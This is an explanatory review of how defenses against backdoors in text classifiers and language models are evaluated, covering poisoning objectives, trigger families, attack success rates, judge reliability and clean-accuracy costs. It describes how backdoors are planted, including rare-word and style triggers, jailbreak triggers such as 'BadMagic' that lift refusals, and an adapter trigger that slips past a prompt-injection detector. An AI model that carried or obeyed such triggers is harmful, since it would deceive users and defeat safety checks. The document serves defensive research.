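# Evaluating defenses against text backdoors when users rely on third-party models

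## What is a text backdoor, and what does the user of someone else's model have to work with?

A backdoor is a hidden behavior that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model. It appears only when the input contains a trigger, which is a pattern the attacker chose. On other inputs the model works normally. Much of the literature calls backdoors "trojans." Researchers first demonstrated them on image classifiers in 2017, and the first study devoted to text followed in 2019. A text backdoor can be planted in a small classifier that detects spam or in a large language model that writes answers.

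An attacker can train a sentiment classifier, a model that labels film reviews as positive or negative, to label any review containing the meaningless word "cf" as positive. Here "cf" is the trigger and "positive" is the target label, the output the attacker wants. The example comes from *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (2020), in which Kurita, Michel and Neubig planted such triggers in BERT, a language model from Google. In one of their test reviews, a critic blames a film on "the dunce of a screenwriting 101 class". The attacked model gave this review a 0.81% probability of being positive. Inserting "cf" raised the probability to 100%.

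The usual way to plant a backdoor is to poison the training data. The attacker takes some of the training examples, adds the trigger to each, changes the label to the target label and mixes them back in with the rest. A model trained on the mixture learns the task and the backdoor together. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *RAP*, write this as minimizing a sum of two terms:

E[L(f(x), y)] + λ · E[L(f(t + x), y_T)]

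L is the training loss (a penalty for wrong answers), f is the model, x is a text and y is its true label. The trigger is t, the target label is y_T, and λ sets the weight given to the backdoor. The first term trains the model to answer correctly on ordinary text, and the second trains it to give the target label whenever the text contains the trigger.

Because of that first term, ordinary testing does not expose the backdoor. In one of Kurita and colleagues' experiments, a clean model scored 92.9% on ordinary film reviews and a backdoored one scored 93.1%, so a user choosing between them on accuracy would have picked the backdoored model. That model classified every negative review containing a trigger as positive.

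When a language model generates text, the attacker picks a target output, because there is no label to flip. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the final report of the US government's TrojAI research program, describes a model that answers the user's question correctly and then moves on to an advertisement for a fictional product. The model also wrote new advertisements to suit the question, beyond those in its training data.

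### Triggers and test data

Most experiments use triggers from four families. *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) applies all four to one sentence from a film review: "well-shot but badly written tale set in a future ravaged by dragons".

| Trigger family | What the attacker does | Usual names of the attack | Part of the sentence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
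| Rare word | Inserts one or more odd tokens | BadNet, RIPPLES | "set in mn a future" |
| Fixed sentence | Inserts the same sentence every time | AddSent, InsertSent | "set in a I watch this 3D movie future" |
| Syntax | Rewrites the text into a chosen grammatical structure | HiddenKiller, SynBkd | "although the story of the war was destroyed" |
| Style | Rewrites the text in a chosen style, here that of the Bible | StyleBkd | "a tale in a time to come, wherein dragons are" |

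Attackers choose rare words as triggers because a common word such as "the" would set off the backdoor constantly and someone would notice. Further training on ordinary text would also tend to overwrite a common trigger. Kurita and colleagues therefore used "cf", "mn", "bb", "tq" and "mb", each of which occurs fewer than 5,000 times in a large corpus of books.

Inserted words and sentences look out of place in the text. To avoid this, *Hidden Killer* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses a sentence structure as the trigger. The researchers chose one that rarely occurs in the training set, which opens with a subordinate clause, and used a paraphrasing model to rewrite the chosen examples to fit it. "There is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" became "when you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure". No single word is the trigger, so deleting one does not obviously help.

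In *Mind the Style of Text!*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2021) tried Shakespeare, the Bible, romantic poetry, song lyrics and tweets as style triggers. They trained the victim model to distinguish original sentences from restyled ones and chose the style it recognized most easily. Because style is a more abstract cue than a word, they added a second training loss that made the model classify each example as poisoned or not.

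The paraphrases are not always as good as the one about the suffering child. The syntactic rewrite of the dragon sentence drops the words "badly written", which carried the review's verdict. If a classifier's prediction then changes, the cause may be the missing verdict rather than the trigger.

These families are still in use. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (November 2026) tests on rare words, a fixed phrase and the same subordinate-clause syntax, with triggers in 10% of the training examples outside the target class. According to Reese and colleagues, TrojAI's text triggers were only single words and short phrases, and none altered a text as a whole. Its text results therefore apply to inserted triggers and provide little evidence about triggers based on syntax or style.

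The test data is fairly uniform too. Four datasets recur (average lengths and sizes from Cui and colleagues):

- SST-2: sentences from film reviews, positive or negative; about 19 words each, 6,920 for training and 1,821 for testing.
- OffensEval, which some papers call OLID: tweets, offensive or not; about 24 words each, 11,915 for training and 859 for testing.
- HSOL: short texts, toxic or not; about 14 words each, 5,823 for training and 2,485 for testing.
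- AG News: news items in four topics (world, sports, business, science and technology); about 38 words each, 108,000 for training and 7,600 for testing.

The target label is usually the one a real attacker would want from a filter, such as "not offensive". All four datasets consist of short texts with a few possible answers, so they differ from what people now ask language models to do.

### How the backdoor reaches the user

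Cui and colleagues criticize earlier work for mixing up situations in which attackers and defenders have quite different powers. They distinguish three situations by what the attacker releases.

In Scenario I, the attacker publishes a dataset, such as a collection of film reviews where some contain "cf" and carry the wrong label. Users train their own models on it. The attacker does not know which model they will choose or how they will train it.

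In Scenario II, the attacker releases a general-purpose pre-trained model, such as a backdoored copy of BERT, and users fine-tune it, meaning that they train it further on their own task. The attacker controls the original training but has only unlabeled text and cannot know what the task will be. In Scenario III, the attacker releases a model already fine-tuned for a particular task, such as sentiment classification, and may have had access to the task data, the model and the whole training process. Users deploy this model as is or fine-tune it again.

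The user's own fine-tuning sometimes weakens a backdoor, but not always. Cui and colleagues planted a rare-word backdoor using SST-2 and then fine-tuned the model on clean IMDB data, a larger set of much longer film reviews. The share of triggered inputs that got the attacker's label fell from 100% to about 17%. When they planted the backdoor with IMDB and fine-tuned on SST-2, the share stayed at 100%. Kurita and colleagues explain that rare-word triggers can survive because they seldom appear in the user's data, so fine-tuning hardly changes the numbers that represent them inside the model. A user who does not know the trigger cannot tell whether fine-tuning has weakened the backdoor.

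Filtering the training data helps only in Scenario I. BKI, an early example, searches the entire training set for words with a suspiciously strong influence and deletes the examples that contain them before training starts. The defender therefore needs access to the poisoned examples before the model learns from them. Someone who downloads a backdoored model doesn't get the attacker's poisoned examples, and the link between "cf" and "positive" is already in the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Filtering their own fine-tuning data wouldn't remove the backdoor, because that data is clean.

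Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020) had already made much the same distinction in *ONION*. In their "pre-training" attack situation, the adversary supplies a dataset and users train the model themselves. In the "post-training" situation, users receive a model that may already contain a backdoor. The terms are a little confusing because "pre-training" is also the name for the first stage of building a language model. A backdoored BERT counts as "post-training" even if the user later fine-tunes it, a case Qi and colleagues test. They considered the post-training situation more common even then, because people were increasingly using third-party models and online interfaces.

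Research on generative models uses the same division. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) distinguishes a defender who trains the model, with access to the data and training algorithm, from one who receives a trained model, with access to its parameters but no control over its training.

### What the defender may hold

Users without access to the training data still vary widely in what else they have to work with. Six resources account for most of the differences between published defenses.

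| What the defender holds | What it makes possible | When the user of someone else's model has it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Searching for poisoned examples before training | When the user trains on a released dataset; rarely with a released model |
| Weights | Reading the parameters, computing gradients, editing or retraining the model | With a downloaded file; normally not with an online service |
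| Output probabilities | Watching the model's confidence move as the input changes | With a downloaded file; with a service only if the provider returns them |
| Labels or text only | Comparing the model's answers to different inputs | Always |
| Clean validation set | Measuring accuracy on ordinary inputs, setting a detector's threshold | If the user has trusted labeled examples of the task |
| Trusted reference model | Comparing the suspect model with one known to be clean | Sometimes for a public base model, seldom for a fine-tuned one |

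A defender who can only send inputs and read outputs has query access. A defender with the model file has weight access, which includes query access because anyone with the file can run the model.

Published defenses combine these resources in different ways. *Plato's Form* (2026) gives its defender the weights and some clean held-out data, but not the training data, the trigger, the target output or even the kind of task in which the backdoor operates. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes a developer who downloads an adapter, a small set of extra weights that specializes a larger model. The adapter is advertised as a security measure that detects prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in text that an application feeds to a language model. Anyone who puts the harmless-looking trigger phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" in front of a prompt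 gets past the check. The developer has the adapter but no training data and no knowledge of the trigger, and the ordinary test scores show nothing wrong.

Papers often describe a defender who sees only the deployed model. This defender may have downloaded the model file and be able to inspect it, alter it and run it as often as they like, or may be a customer of an online service who sends text and gets back whatever the provider chooses to return. Papers do not always distinguish between these two cases.

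In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026), the defender downloads a fine-tuned language model from a public repository, then only types inputs and reads outputs, with no access to the weights. But anyone who runs a downloaded model has its weights. The paper also notes that they often lack a clean original to compare those weights with. The restriction is therefore best read as a choice of method. It makes the test simple to run and, in principle, usable on an online service. People who download models may be able to do more.

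In *RAP*, Yang and colleagues consider a user who either receives a finished model or has the third party train one on its own platform. The user has a clean validation set but no training data. The defense edits the numbers that represent one rare word inside the model and then reads output probabilities. This is easy for a user who has the model file, but on someone else's platform it works only if the owner allows the edit. *ONION* needs less access to the suspect model because it changes only the incoming text. It also needs clean validation data to set its threshold, and a second, trusted language model to judge how fluent the text is.

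Only audio research provides a strict version of the online case. In *STEP* (2026), the defender gets a single predicted label per query, without probabilities, and may not modify anything. This setting applies directly to a text classifier behind an online interface, though the paper's results may not carry over to text.

### Why TrojAI inspected finished models

TrojAI began in 2020 as a program of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for US intelligence agencies. From the start it concentrated on defenses that work on a model after training has ended. Reese and colleagues give a practical reason for this focus. Many organizations get their models from vendors or open repositories, or build on somebody else's pre-trained model, and often have little or no view of the original training data. Checking the finished model does not require control over how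 it was trained. The program left the search for poisoned data largely outside its initial scope.

The evaluation team built 19,264 models across text, images and other domains, roughly half of them with backdoors, and research teams submitted software to identify the backdoored ones. The research teams had sets of example models to learn from. An ordinary user with one suspicious download has no such set. This matters because Reese and colleagues found that methods based on weight statistics did best when such sets were available.

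A user who has only the finished model can try to detect a backdoor or try to remove one. Detection can miss a backdoor. Removal usually makes the model somewhat less accurate on ordinary inputs, with no benefit if the model had no backdoor.

It is hard to judge how often users face this problem outside the laboratory. Reese and colleagues write that hidden triggers are not currently turning up in the wild, and that running TrojAI's detection methods on models from public repositories had revealed no coordinated attacks on widely deployed systems. They warn that this does not guarantee safety. Their warning seems right, especially for large language models, for which they say traditional detection methods are no longer computationally feasible.

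## What does attack success rate count, and when does it mislead?

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs for which the model gives the attacker's target output. For a classifier, the count leaves out inputs whose true label is already the target label. *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* (2024) writes it in this form:

ASR = (1/M) · Σ 1[f(T(xᵢ)) = y_T], over the M test inputs whose true label is not y_T

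T(xᵢ) is the input xᵢ with the trigger added. As before, f is the model and y_T is the target label. 1[…] equals 1 when the model gives the target label and 0 otherwise. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models*, call the same quantity the label flip rate. That name is more exact because only an input whose true label differs from the target can flip.

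Suppose a test set has 500 negative and 500 positive film reviews, and the target label is "positive". After a defense, the model labels 100 of the triggered negative reviews as positive, so the ASR is 20%. It also correctly labels 475 of the triggered positive reviews as positive. Counting all 1,000 reviews gives 575 "successes", or 57.5%. By that count, a model with no backdoor and a 5% error rate in each class would score 50%. With two balanced classes, the scale therefore starts near 50% instead of near 0%, and a defense that stopped four-fifths of the attacks seems to have stopped less than half.

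Some published attack success rates (ASRs) may include inputs that already belong to the target class. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for generative models, reports an ASR of 51% to 57% on SST-2, which has two classes, for four chat models that nobody had attacked. It also reports about 27% on AG News, which has four classes, for a backdoored GPT-2 reading text without the trigger. Counting target-class inputs would produce rates of roughly a half with two classes and a quarter with four, but so would random guessing, so the cause is uncertain.

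For defenses that reject suspicious inputs, Cui and colleagues count a rejected triggered input as a failed attack. A defense that rejected every input would therefore have an attack success rate (ASR) of zero, which is one reason to read ASR together with performance on clean inputs.

### What a model without a backdoor would score

A clean model also gives the target label to some triggered inputs, either because it makes an ordinary mistake or because the trigger has changed the text so much that the target label is now a reasonable answer, or even the right one. An attack success rate means little unless it is compared with the clean model's rate.

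Cui and colleagues found ASRs of around 20% for classifiers trained on no poisoned data. They also took poisoned training sets, removed every poisoned example, and trained on all the clean ones. They call this the "Oracle", since no real defender would know exactly which examples to remove. On SST-2, the Oracle's ASR was still between 12% and 32%.

Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, ran a similar comparison and proposed a new measure, the attack success rate difference:

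ASRD = |ASR of the poisoned model − ASR of a clean model|, on the same triggered inputs

The table gives the floors from both studies, in percent. All the models are versions of BERT.

| Trigger | SST-2, Cui and colleagues | HSOL, Cui and colleagues | AG News, Cui and colleagues | SST-2, Shen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 12.28 | 7.81 | 0.89 | 8.92 |
| Fixed sentence | 15.35 | 7.97 | 0.54 | not tested |
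| Syntax | 32.46 | 7.72 | 4.96 | 25.46 |
| Style (Bible) | 29.02 | 3.78 | 5.01 | 79.98 |

The two studies roughly agree on rare words and syntax but are far apart on style. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, a clean model gave the target label to 80% of the reviews rewritten in Biblical style, and the backdoored model gave it to 94.7%. They conclude that most of this attack's apparent success does not come from a backdoor. Cui and colleagues' floor of 29% would not support so strong a conclusion. The restyled sentences probably differed between the studies, though that is a guess. Because a floor from one paper may not hold in another, researchers have to measure it on the triggered inputs they test.

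A floor also allows a correction. Suppose the backdoor decides the label for a share b of the inputs, and on the rest the model behaves like a clean one, with floor c. Then ASR = b + (1 − b)c, which gives b = (ASR − c)/(1 − c). Dividing the b after a defense by the b before it cancels the 1 − c:

remaining effect = (defended ASR − floor) / (undefended ASR − floor)

Cui and colleagues tested ONION, the defense that deletes words which make a text less fluent, against the rare-word backdoor on SST-2. The ASR fell from 100% to 20.5%. After subtracting the floor of 12.28% from both rates, the remaining effect is 8.22/87.72, or about 9%. On AG News, ONION left an ASR about half as high, at 10.19%, but the floor there is only 0.89%, so the remaining effect is also about 9%.

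The same reasoning makes style triggers look stronger than their ASRD suggests. With a floor of 80%, a backdoor could add at most 20 points. The Biblical one added 14.7, or 74% of what was possible, while the syntactic one added 72.7 out of a possible 74.5, or 98%. By ASRD, the syntactic backdoor looks five times as strong. ASRD is the better measure of how many more inputs the attacker gets through, while the corrected share is the better measure of how reliably the trigger works on inputs where it can make a difference.

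The correction is approximate. ONION edits the text, so the floor should come from a clean model run on the edited text, but the Oracle models were run on the unedited version. A defense that rejects inputs can also push ASR below the floor. RAP, the defense that relies on output probabilities, left an ASR of 3.62% against the rare-word backdoor on HSOL, where the floor is 7.81%. Subtracting the floor gives a negative effect because RAP also rejected triggered inputs that a clean model would have mislabeled. ASRD hides such cases because it uses the absolute value of the difference, so four points below the floor gives the same score as four points above it.

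Users of a downloaded model usually can't measure the floor, because they lack the data to train a clean model for comparison.

### Does the triggered text still mean the same?

High floors are partly a problem with the triggers, since a rewrite can change the verdict of a review. Cui and colleagues therefore recommend checking triggered texts for validity (whether they keep their meaning) and stealth (whether they look normal). Their averages for SST-2 were:

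| Trigger | Similarity to the original (100 = same) | Change in perplexity | Change in grammar errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 92.97 | +413 | +0.74 |
| Fixed sentence | 83.78 | −142 | +0.04 |
| Syntax | 66.49 | −167 | +0.71 |
| Style | 59.42 | +228 | −2.61 |

The similarity score comes from the Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts can be compared. The syntactic and style rewrites score lowest, and on SST-2 they also have the highest floors. But low similarity doesn't always come with a high floor. On HSOL the syntactic rewrites have a similarity of only 40, yet a clean model gives the target label to fewer than 8% of them. Similarity covers everything in a text, while the classifier only has to decide whether the text is toxic. High similarity doesn't guarantee that the correct label stays the same either, since deleting "not"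 barely changes a sentence but can reverse its label.

Asking whether the original label still fits is more direct. *BITE* (Gupta, Yan and Ren, 2022) describes an attack that works many ordinary words into a text, and it scores this "label consistency" separately from similarity. In its example, "I don't like this movie" becomes "just really don't like this film", which is clumsy but still negative. The paper also scores how natural the altered texts read and how suspicious they look among clean training examples.

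Perplexity measures how poorly a language model such as GPT-2 predicts a text, so strange words raise it. Average perplexity can mislead. Inserting the fixed sentence "I watch this 3D movie" lowered it on SST-2, even though the insertion interrupts other sentences and any human reader would notice it. Inserting a rare word raised perplexity by 1,374 on HSOL but by only 18 on AG News, where the texts are nearly three times as long and one odd word has less effect.

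By the fixed rules of grammar checkers, the style rewrites improved the reviews, but they also changed their meaning the most. Neither perplexity nor grammar shows that the same sentence recurs across inputs, which a person reading a spam filter's log might well notice. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that both language measures are incomplete and that the similarity score does not establish validity on its own. They find human checks convincing but impractical for every sentence.

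### Counting success in generated text

For generated answers, researchers need a rule for deciding which outputs count as successful attacks, because there is no true class to exclude. The choice of rule can change the ASR more than a defense does.

The simplest rule checks for a fixed string. *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding* (2026) counts an attack as successful if the model labels vulnerable code "safe", if a code comment contains the attacker's web address, or if generated code matches a pattern typical of an insecure database query. The label and the address are hard to dispute, but the code pattern is less reliable because it would probably miss the same query if the model assembled it on a separate line.

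Attackers often want the model to answer harmful requests that it would normally refuse, and no single string identifies success in these cases. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) uses a list of refusal phrases and counts every response without one as a success. Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, also count any non-refusal as a success. This rule counts gibberish as a success, so a defense that damages the model's writing can seem to have failed. A defense can also seem to have worked because it makes the model begin with "I'm sorry", even if harmful instructions follow.

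Another language model can judge whether an attack succeeded. In *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (2026), the judge follows written rules that count detailed harmful content as a success even after a short disclaimer, but don't count a promise to help without any substance. These rules deal with the faults of the refusal list if the judge applies them correctly.

Judges often don't. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares automated judges with the majority votes of human raters on 596 responses. Precision is the share of a judge's "successes" that humans also call successes, and recall is the share of the humans' successes that the judge finds. A classifier built for the purpose had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974. Three general language models had precisions of 0.81 to 0.94, but their recall ran from 0.65 down to 0.06. The effect on ASR follows from the definitions:

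reported ASR = true ASR × recall / precision

If the true ASR is 50%, the classifier's estimate is 58%. A language model with a precision of 0.9 gives an estimate of 36% if its recall is 0.65, and 3% if its recall is 0.06. The paper recommends correcting ASR for precision. This removes false successes but doesn't account for missed ones, which were the larger problem for the language models, so the correction should also include recall. A precision measured on the undefended model also no longer applies once a defense has made real successes rare, because false alarms then make up a larger share of what the judge flags.

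Adding one refusal sentence before an otherwise unchanged harmful answer reversed the language models' verdicts 39% to 88% of the time. This is a serious problem for testing defenses because a partly effective defense might produce such answers.

Using the same judge for every model does not guarantee a fair ranking. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites an attack that succeeded 24% of the time on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet according to a rule-based judge. With ChatGPT as judge, the figures were 64% and 36%, which reversed the order. In *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026), the attack success rate of one attack ranges from 6% to 88% depending on the judge, partly because the attack also used the judge to search for a prompt. Both examples involve jailbreaks, which are prompts that get an ordinary model to drop its refusals, rather than backdoors. Work on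 jailbreak backdoors uses the same kinds of judges and often the same test prompts, so it probably has the same problem.

### Floors for generated text

Attack success rate (ASR) needs to be compared with an unmodified model's rate for generative models as much as for classifiers. When Li and colleagues added the trigger word "BadMagic" to harmful requests, an unmodified Mistral-7B complied with 83% of them and the backdoored version with 90%. For Llama-2-13B, the rates were 16% and 91%. The two backdoored models have nearly the same ASR, but the backdoor made a large difference only in Llama.

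The result for Mistral changes if the baseline is the backdoored model without the trigger. That model complied with 58% of the requests, so the trigger added 32 percentage points. Its backdoor training had included refusals of harmful requests without the trigger, which probably made it more cautious than the original model. An evaluation can report both the increase over this baseline, which shows how much the trigger controls, and the increase over the original model, which shows what the attacker gained overall.

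Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) use such controls in *ToxScreen*, a collection of about 800 backdoored language models. They measure ASR with and without the trigger, fix one judge for each kind of target output and train a matching clean model for every setup. When the backdoor makes a model hostile to a particular person, they count only the responses that discuss that person. They also insert about 24,000 random vocabulary tokens into the prompts, one at a time, and record the ASR of each. The real trigger's ASR has to stand out from these. This baseline needs no clean model, so it suits someone who has only the suspect one.

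For backdoors in a model's reasoning, attack success rate can count how often the model writes the attacker's false reasoning step or how often it reaches the attacker's exact answer. *BadChain* (2024) plants the false step through worked examples in the prompt. In Li and colleagues' version for school mathematics problems, the step multiplies the correct answer by 2.1. Llama-2-7B wrote the false step in 82.5% of cases but reached the attacker's exact answer in only 8.6%. To reach that answer, a model must first solve the problem, and Llama-2-7B solved only 21% of the problems without the attack. The larger Llama-3-70B wrote the false step in 99.2% of cases and reached the attacker's answer in 84.4%. The smaller model's 8.6% reflects poor arithmetic more than a weak backdoor, and its user still gets a wrong answer.

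### Small test sets and averages

Even with a sound rule, an ASR is an estimate from a limited number of inputs. ONION's 20.5% on SST-2 corresponds to 187 successes on 912 negative reviews. The usual 95% confidence interval is p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed rate and n is the number of inputs, which gives a margin of 2.6 points. The floor of 12.28% has a margin of about 2.1 points. If the two errors are independent, the share of the backdoor's effect that remained, estimated at 9%, has a 95% interval of about 5% to 13%.

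Tests of generative models tend to be smaller. *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* uses 208 prompts for most tests and 88 for one comparison, which at an ASR of 50% means margins of about 7 and 10 points. Li and colleagues set aside 120 prompts for jailbreak tests. Their five attacks on Llama-2-7B scored between 82% and 88%, with a margin of about 6 points on each, so the order of the five means little. To find out how often its backdoor goes off without the trigger in one task, *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding* uses 28 inputs. Even zero out of 28 would be compatible with a true rate of about 10%. (The formula above fails at 0% and 100%, where it gives a margin of zero; an exact binomial interval does not.)

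These intervals account only for variation in the choice of test inputs. Training the same backdoor again can produce a stronger or weaker one. Cui and colleagues averaged five runs because results for backdoors in pre-trained models varied so much.

Averaging ASR over triggers is riskier because it can hide a backdoor that survives the defense. Li and colleagues tested five backdoors that force a model to refuse harmless requests, then fine-tuned each model on 100 clean examples. The average ASR fell from 84% to 38%. It fell to 8.5% with the trigger "Current year: 2024" and to 11% with "Discussing OpenAI", but with "BadMagic" it was still 70%. A user whose model contains the "BadMagic" backdoor therefore gets almost no protection from this fine-tuning.

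Cui and colleagues object to reporting only the trigger with the highest success rate. An attacker who releases a general-purpose model can't know in advance which trigger will survive the user's fine-tuning, so the highest rate overstates the attack. Their objection is fair when rating attacks, but when rating a defense, the defense's weakest result matters more because the user doesn't know which trigger they face. Papers should report the success rate for every trigger and retest the one with the highest rate on fresh inputs, since the highest of several noisy estimates is usually a little too high.

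## How are a drop in attack success and a loss of clean accuracy weighed against each other?

To weigh a defense's protection against its cost, Qi and colleagues used two differences in *ONION*:

ΔASR = ASR without the defense − ASR with the defense

ΔCACC = CACC without the defense − CACC with the defense

Clean accuracy (CACC) is a model's accuracy on inputs without a trigger. A good defense has a large ΔASR, the drop in attack success rate, and a small ΔCACC, the drop in clean accuracy, both measured in percentage points. The names for these drops vary. In *TROJANZOO*, a test platform for backdoors in image models, Pang, Zhang and colleagues call them "attack rate deduction" and "clean accuracy drop". They also use "clean accuracy drop" for the accuracy a model loses when someone plants the backdoor, so readers have to check which loss is shown in a table.

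A user cannot tell from ΔASR alone how many attacks still succeed. Against a rare-word trigger in BERT, ONION cut the ASR on SST-2 film reviews from 100% to 38.05%, a ΔASR of 61.95. Qi and colleagues also tested a common-word trigger in a BERT model that they had fine-tuned on clean data after planting the backdoor. ONION cut that attack's ASR from 65.64% to 20.43%. The ΔASR was smaller, at 45.21, but about half as many attacks succeeded as with the rare-word trigger.

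The remaining ASR can mislead too, because some attacks are weak to begin with. On a BiLSTM, an older type of network, the common-word trigger worked 58.28% of the time without a defense and 45.88% with ONION. RIPPLES, a rare-word attack on BERT, fell from 100% to 62.30% with ONION. The attack on the BiLSTM has the lower remaining rate, but ONION reduced it by only 12.40 points, compared with 37.70 for RIPPLES. Papers should therefore report the rates both before and after the defense.

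ΔCACC measures the net change in clean accuracy. In the rare-word experiment, CACC fell from 90.88% to 89.95%, or 17 fewer correct answers on 1,821 test reviews. ONION may have caused 17 new errors, or it may have caused 50 and corrected 33 others. In two of the experiments on OffensEval, accuracy rose by 0.35 and 0.47 points, but these gains amount to three or four of the 859 test tweets and are probably noise.

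### The cost on a clean model

Most downloaded models probably have no backdoor, so most users who apply a defense lose some accuracy without any benefit. Qi and colleagues also measured this loss on SST-2, where ONION lowered accuracy by 0.88 points for a clean BERT and 0.93 points for the backdoored one.

A defense can reduce accuracy on clean inputs by very different amounts in clean and backdoored models. Cui and colleagues tested RAP, which adds a word to the input and monitors the model's confidence. On SST-2, a model with a rare-word backdoor lost 2.5 points of accuracy, while a clean model fell from 91.10% to 45.74%. On HSOL, the clean model lost 2.3 points and the backdoored one lost 47. Someone who tested only backdoored models would have missed the clean model's large loss on SST-2.

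Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, combine the two costs into an expected loss:

expected loss = (1 − q) · ΔCACC on a clean model + q · ΔCACC on a backdoored model

Here q is the probability that the model has a backdoor. Published tables usually give only the case q = 1. If q is 1%, RAP's expected loss on SST-2 is 0.99 × 45.36 + 0.01 × 2.52, or about 45 points.

Xu and colleagues tested image classifiers. For each backdoored model, they trained a "twin" with the same settings, data order and random seed but with at most ten poisoned images, and they applied the same defense to both. Against a simple attack, fine-tuning lowered the backdoored model's clean accuracy by 1.01 points and the twin's by 0.13. A defense called SAU lowered the backdoored model's by 1.39 points and the twin's by 2.70. The usual figure, the backdoored model's loss, would therefore have overstated the loss from fine-tuning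 for the owner of a clean model nearly eightfold, and understated the loss from SAU by about half.

Sometimes the usual figure is negative, as if the defense had improved the model. Xu and colleagues traced many of these gains to the way the benchmark trains its models. In *BackdoorBench* (2024), a large collection of attacks and defenses for images, three of the sixteen attacks use a training schedule that never reduces the learning rate (the size of each training step). This leaves the models undertrained, so fine-tuning them as a defense makes up some of the missing training. For one attack, changing only the schedule turned an average gain of 1.84 points on the twins into a loss of 0.78. For another, the opposite change turned a loss of 0.50 into a gain of 2.08.

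These numbers do not carry over to text, but the same problem might arise there. If an attacker trained a text model carelessly, a later defense could appear not to reduce clean accuracy. The loss also depends on the amount of clean data. Fine-pruning, which removes little-used neurons and then retrains the model, lowered a clean image model's accuracy by 3.79 points with 1% of the clean data and by 0.28 points with all of it.

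Few papers report enough to calculate an expected loss. *SoK* (Abad, Krček et al., 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defenses, most of them for images. Among defenses from AI conferences, about 65% had a reported attack success rate, but only 48% had a reported clean accuracy. For those from security conferences, the figures were about 80% and 39%. Most of the papers did not discuss how the defense affects an unattacked model.

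Abad and colleagues tested defenses on unattacked models using CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images. Average accuracy was 39.6% after I-BAU, 3.6% after AIBD and 82.4% after BadExpert, all of which are defenses for finished models. They ran every defense with its default settings, which may have made some perform worse than they could. But a user with no triggered inputs to tune on would probably use the defaults too.

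### Counting rejected inputs

Two error rates describe defenses that accept or reject inputs rather than changing the input or the model. The false rejection rate (FRR) is the share of clean inputs that the defense rejects, and the false acceptance rate (FAR) is the share of triggered inputs that it accepts. Many papers, including *ConfGuard* (2025), which presents a detector for generative models, instead report a false positive rate, which is the FRR, and a true positive rate, which is 100% minus the FAR.

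To compare these defenses with others, Cui and colleagues convert rejections into ASR and CACC. Besides counting a rejected triggered input as a failed attack, they count a rejected clean input as an error:

ASR with the defense = share of triggered inputs that the defense accepts and the model gives the target label

CACC with the defense = share of clean inputs that the defense accepts and the model classifies correctly

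If a defense is equally likely to reject clean inputs that the model gets right and ones it gets wrong, clean accuracy (CACC) with the defense is (1 − FRR) times CACC without it, where FRR is the false rejection rate. STRIP changes some of an input's words several times and rejects the input if the predictions hardly vary. Its FRR on SST-2 was 5%, so CACC should fall from 91.21% to about 86.6%, and Cui and colleagues measured 87.37%.

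The conversion penalizes cautious systems. For example, if a mail filter holds a message for a person to read, the conversion counts that as the same error as deleting it.

Yang and colleagues, who developed RAP, instead compute FRR and FAR only on inputs to which the model gives a protected label. The user chooses this label, such as "inoffensive", because an attacker would probably want it, and RAP checks only the inputs that receive it. An FRR of 1% therefore means that RAP rejects less than 1% of all clean inputs. It rejects 0.5% of them if the model calls half of them inoffensive, and 0.9% if the model calls 90% of them inoffensive.

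Published false rejection rates (FRR) for RAP differ widely. The FRR is between 0.7% and 1.6% in Yang and colleagues' main tests, but in Cui and colleagues' tests it is 73% to 85% on AG News and, for backdoored models, 34% to 50% on HSOL. The gap may arise because Cui and colleagues checked every input, including those the model assigned to other labels. RAP rejects an input if the added word barely lowers the probability of the protected label, and that probability is already near zero when the model has assigned the input to another label. Checking every input would therefore reject nearly everything outside the protected class, which is three-quarters of AG News, with its four classes, and half of HSOL if its two classes are about equal in size.

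Most of Cui and colleagues' figures for these two datasets are close to that. But it is still a guess, and it does not fit their SST-2 results, where the FRR ranges from 3% to 63%. Either way, two FRRs are comparable only if the researchers counted the same inputs.

A detector's false rejection rate (FRR), the share of clean texts it rejects, has to be read together with its false acceptance rate (FAR), the share of poisoned texts it accepts, because moving the threshold lowers one and raises the other. Yang and colleagues set the threshold so that the defense rejects a chosen share of clean validation texts. When that share was 1%, the FAR for a rare-word trigger in IMDB film reviews was 0.20% with RAP and 3.88% with STRIP.

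The false rejection rate (FRR) in use can differ from the one allowed. RAP's was 1.61% on a set of toxic comments, when the allowed rate was 1%. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models that generate text by filling in masked words. It uses 50 clean prompts to set its threshold for an FRR of 5%, so the threshold depends on two or three prompts. On models without a backdoor, the FRR on new prompts was between 5.2% and 7.6%, which seems good for such a small sample.

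### Combined scores

A leaderboard needs one number per entry. The TrojAI program used a score called Fidelity, which Reese and colleagues define as:

Fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × accuracy after / accuracy before

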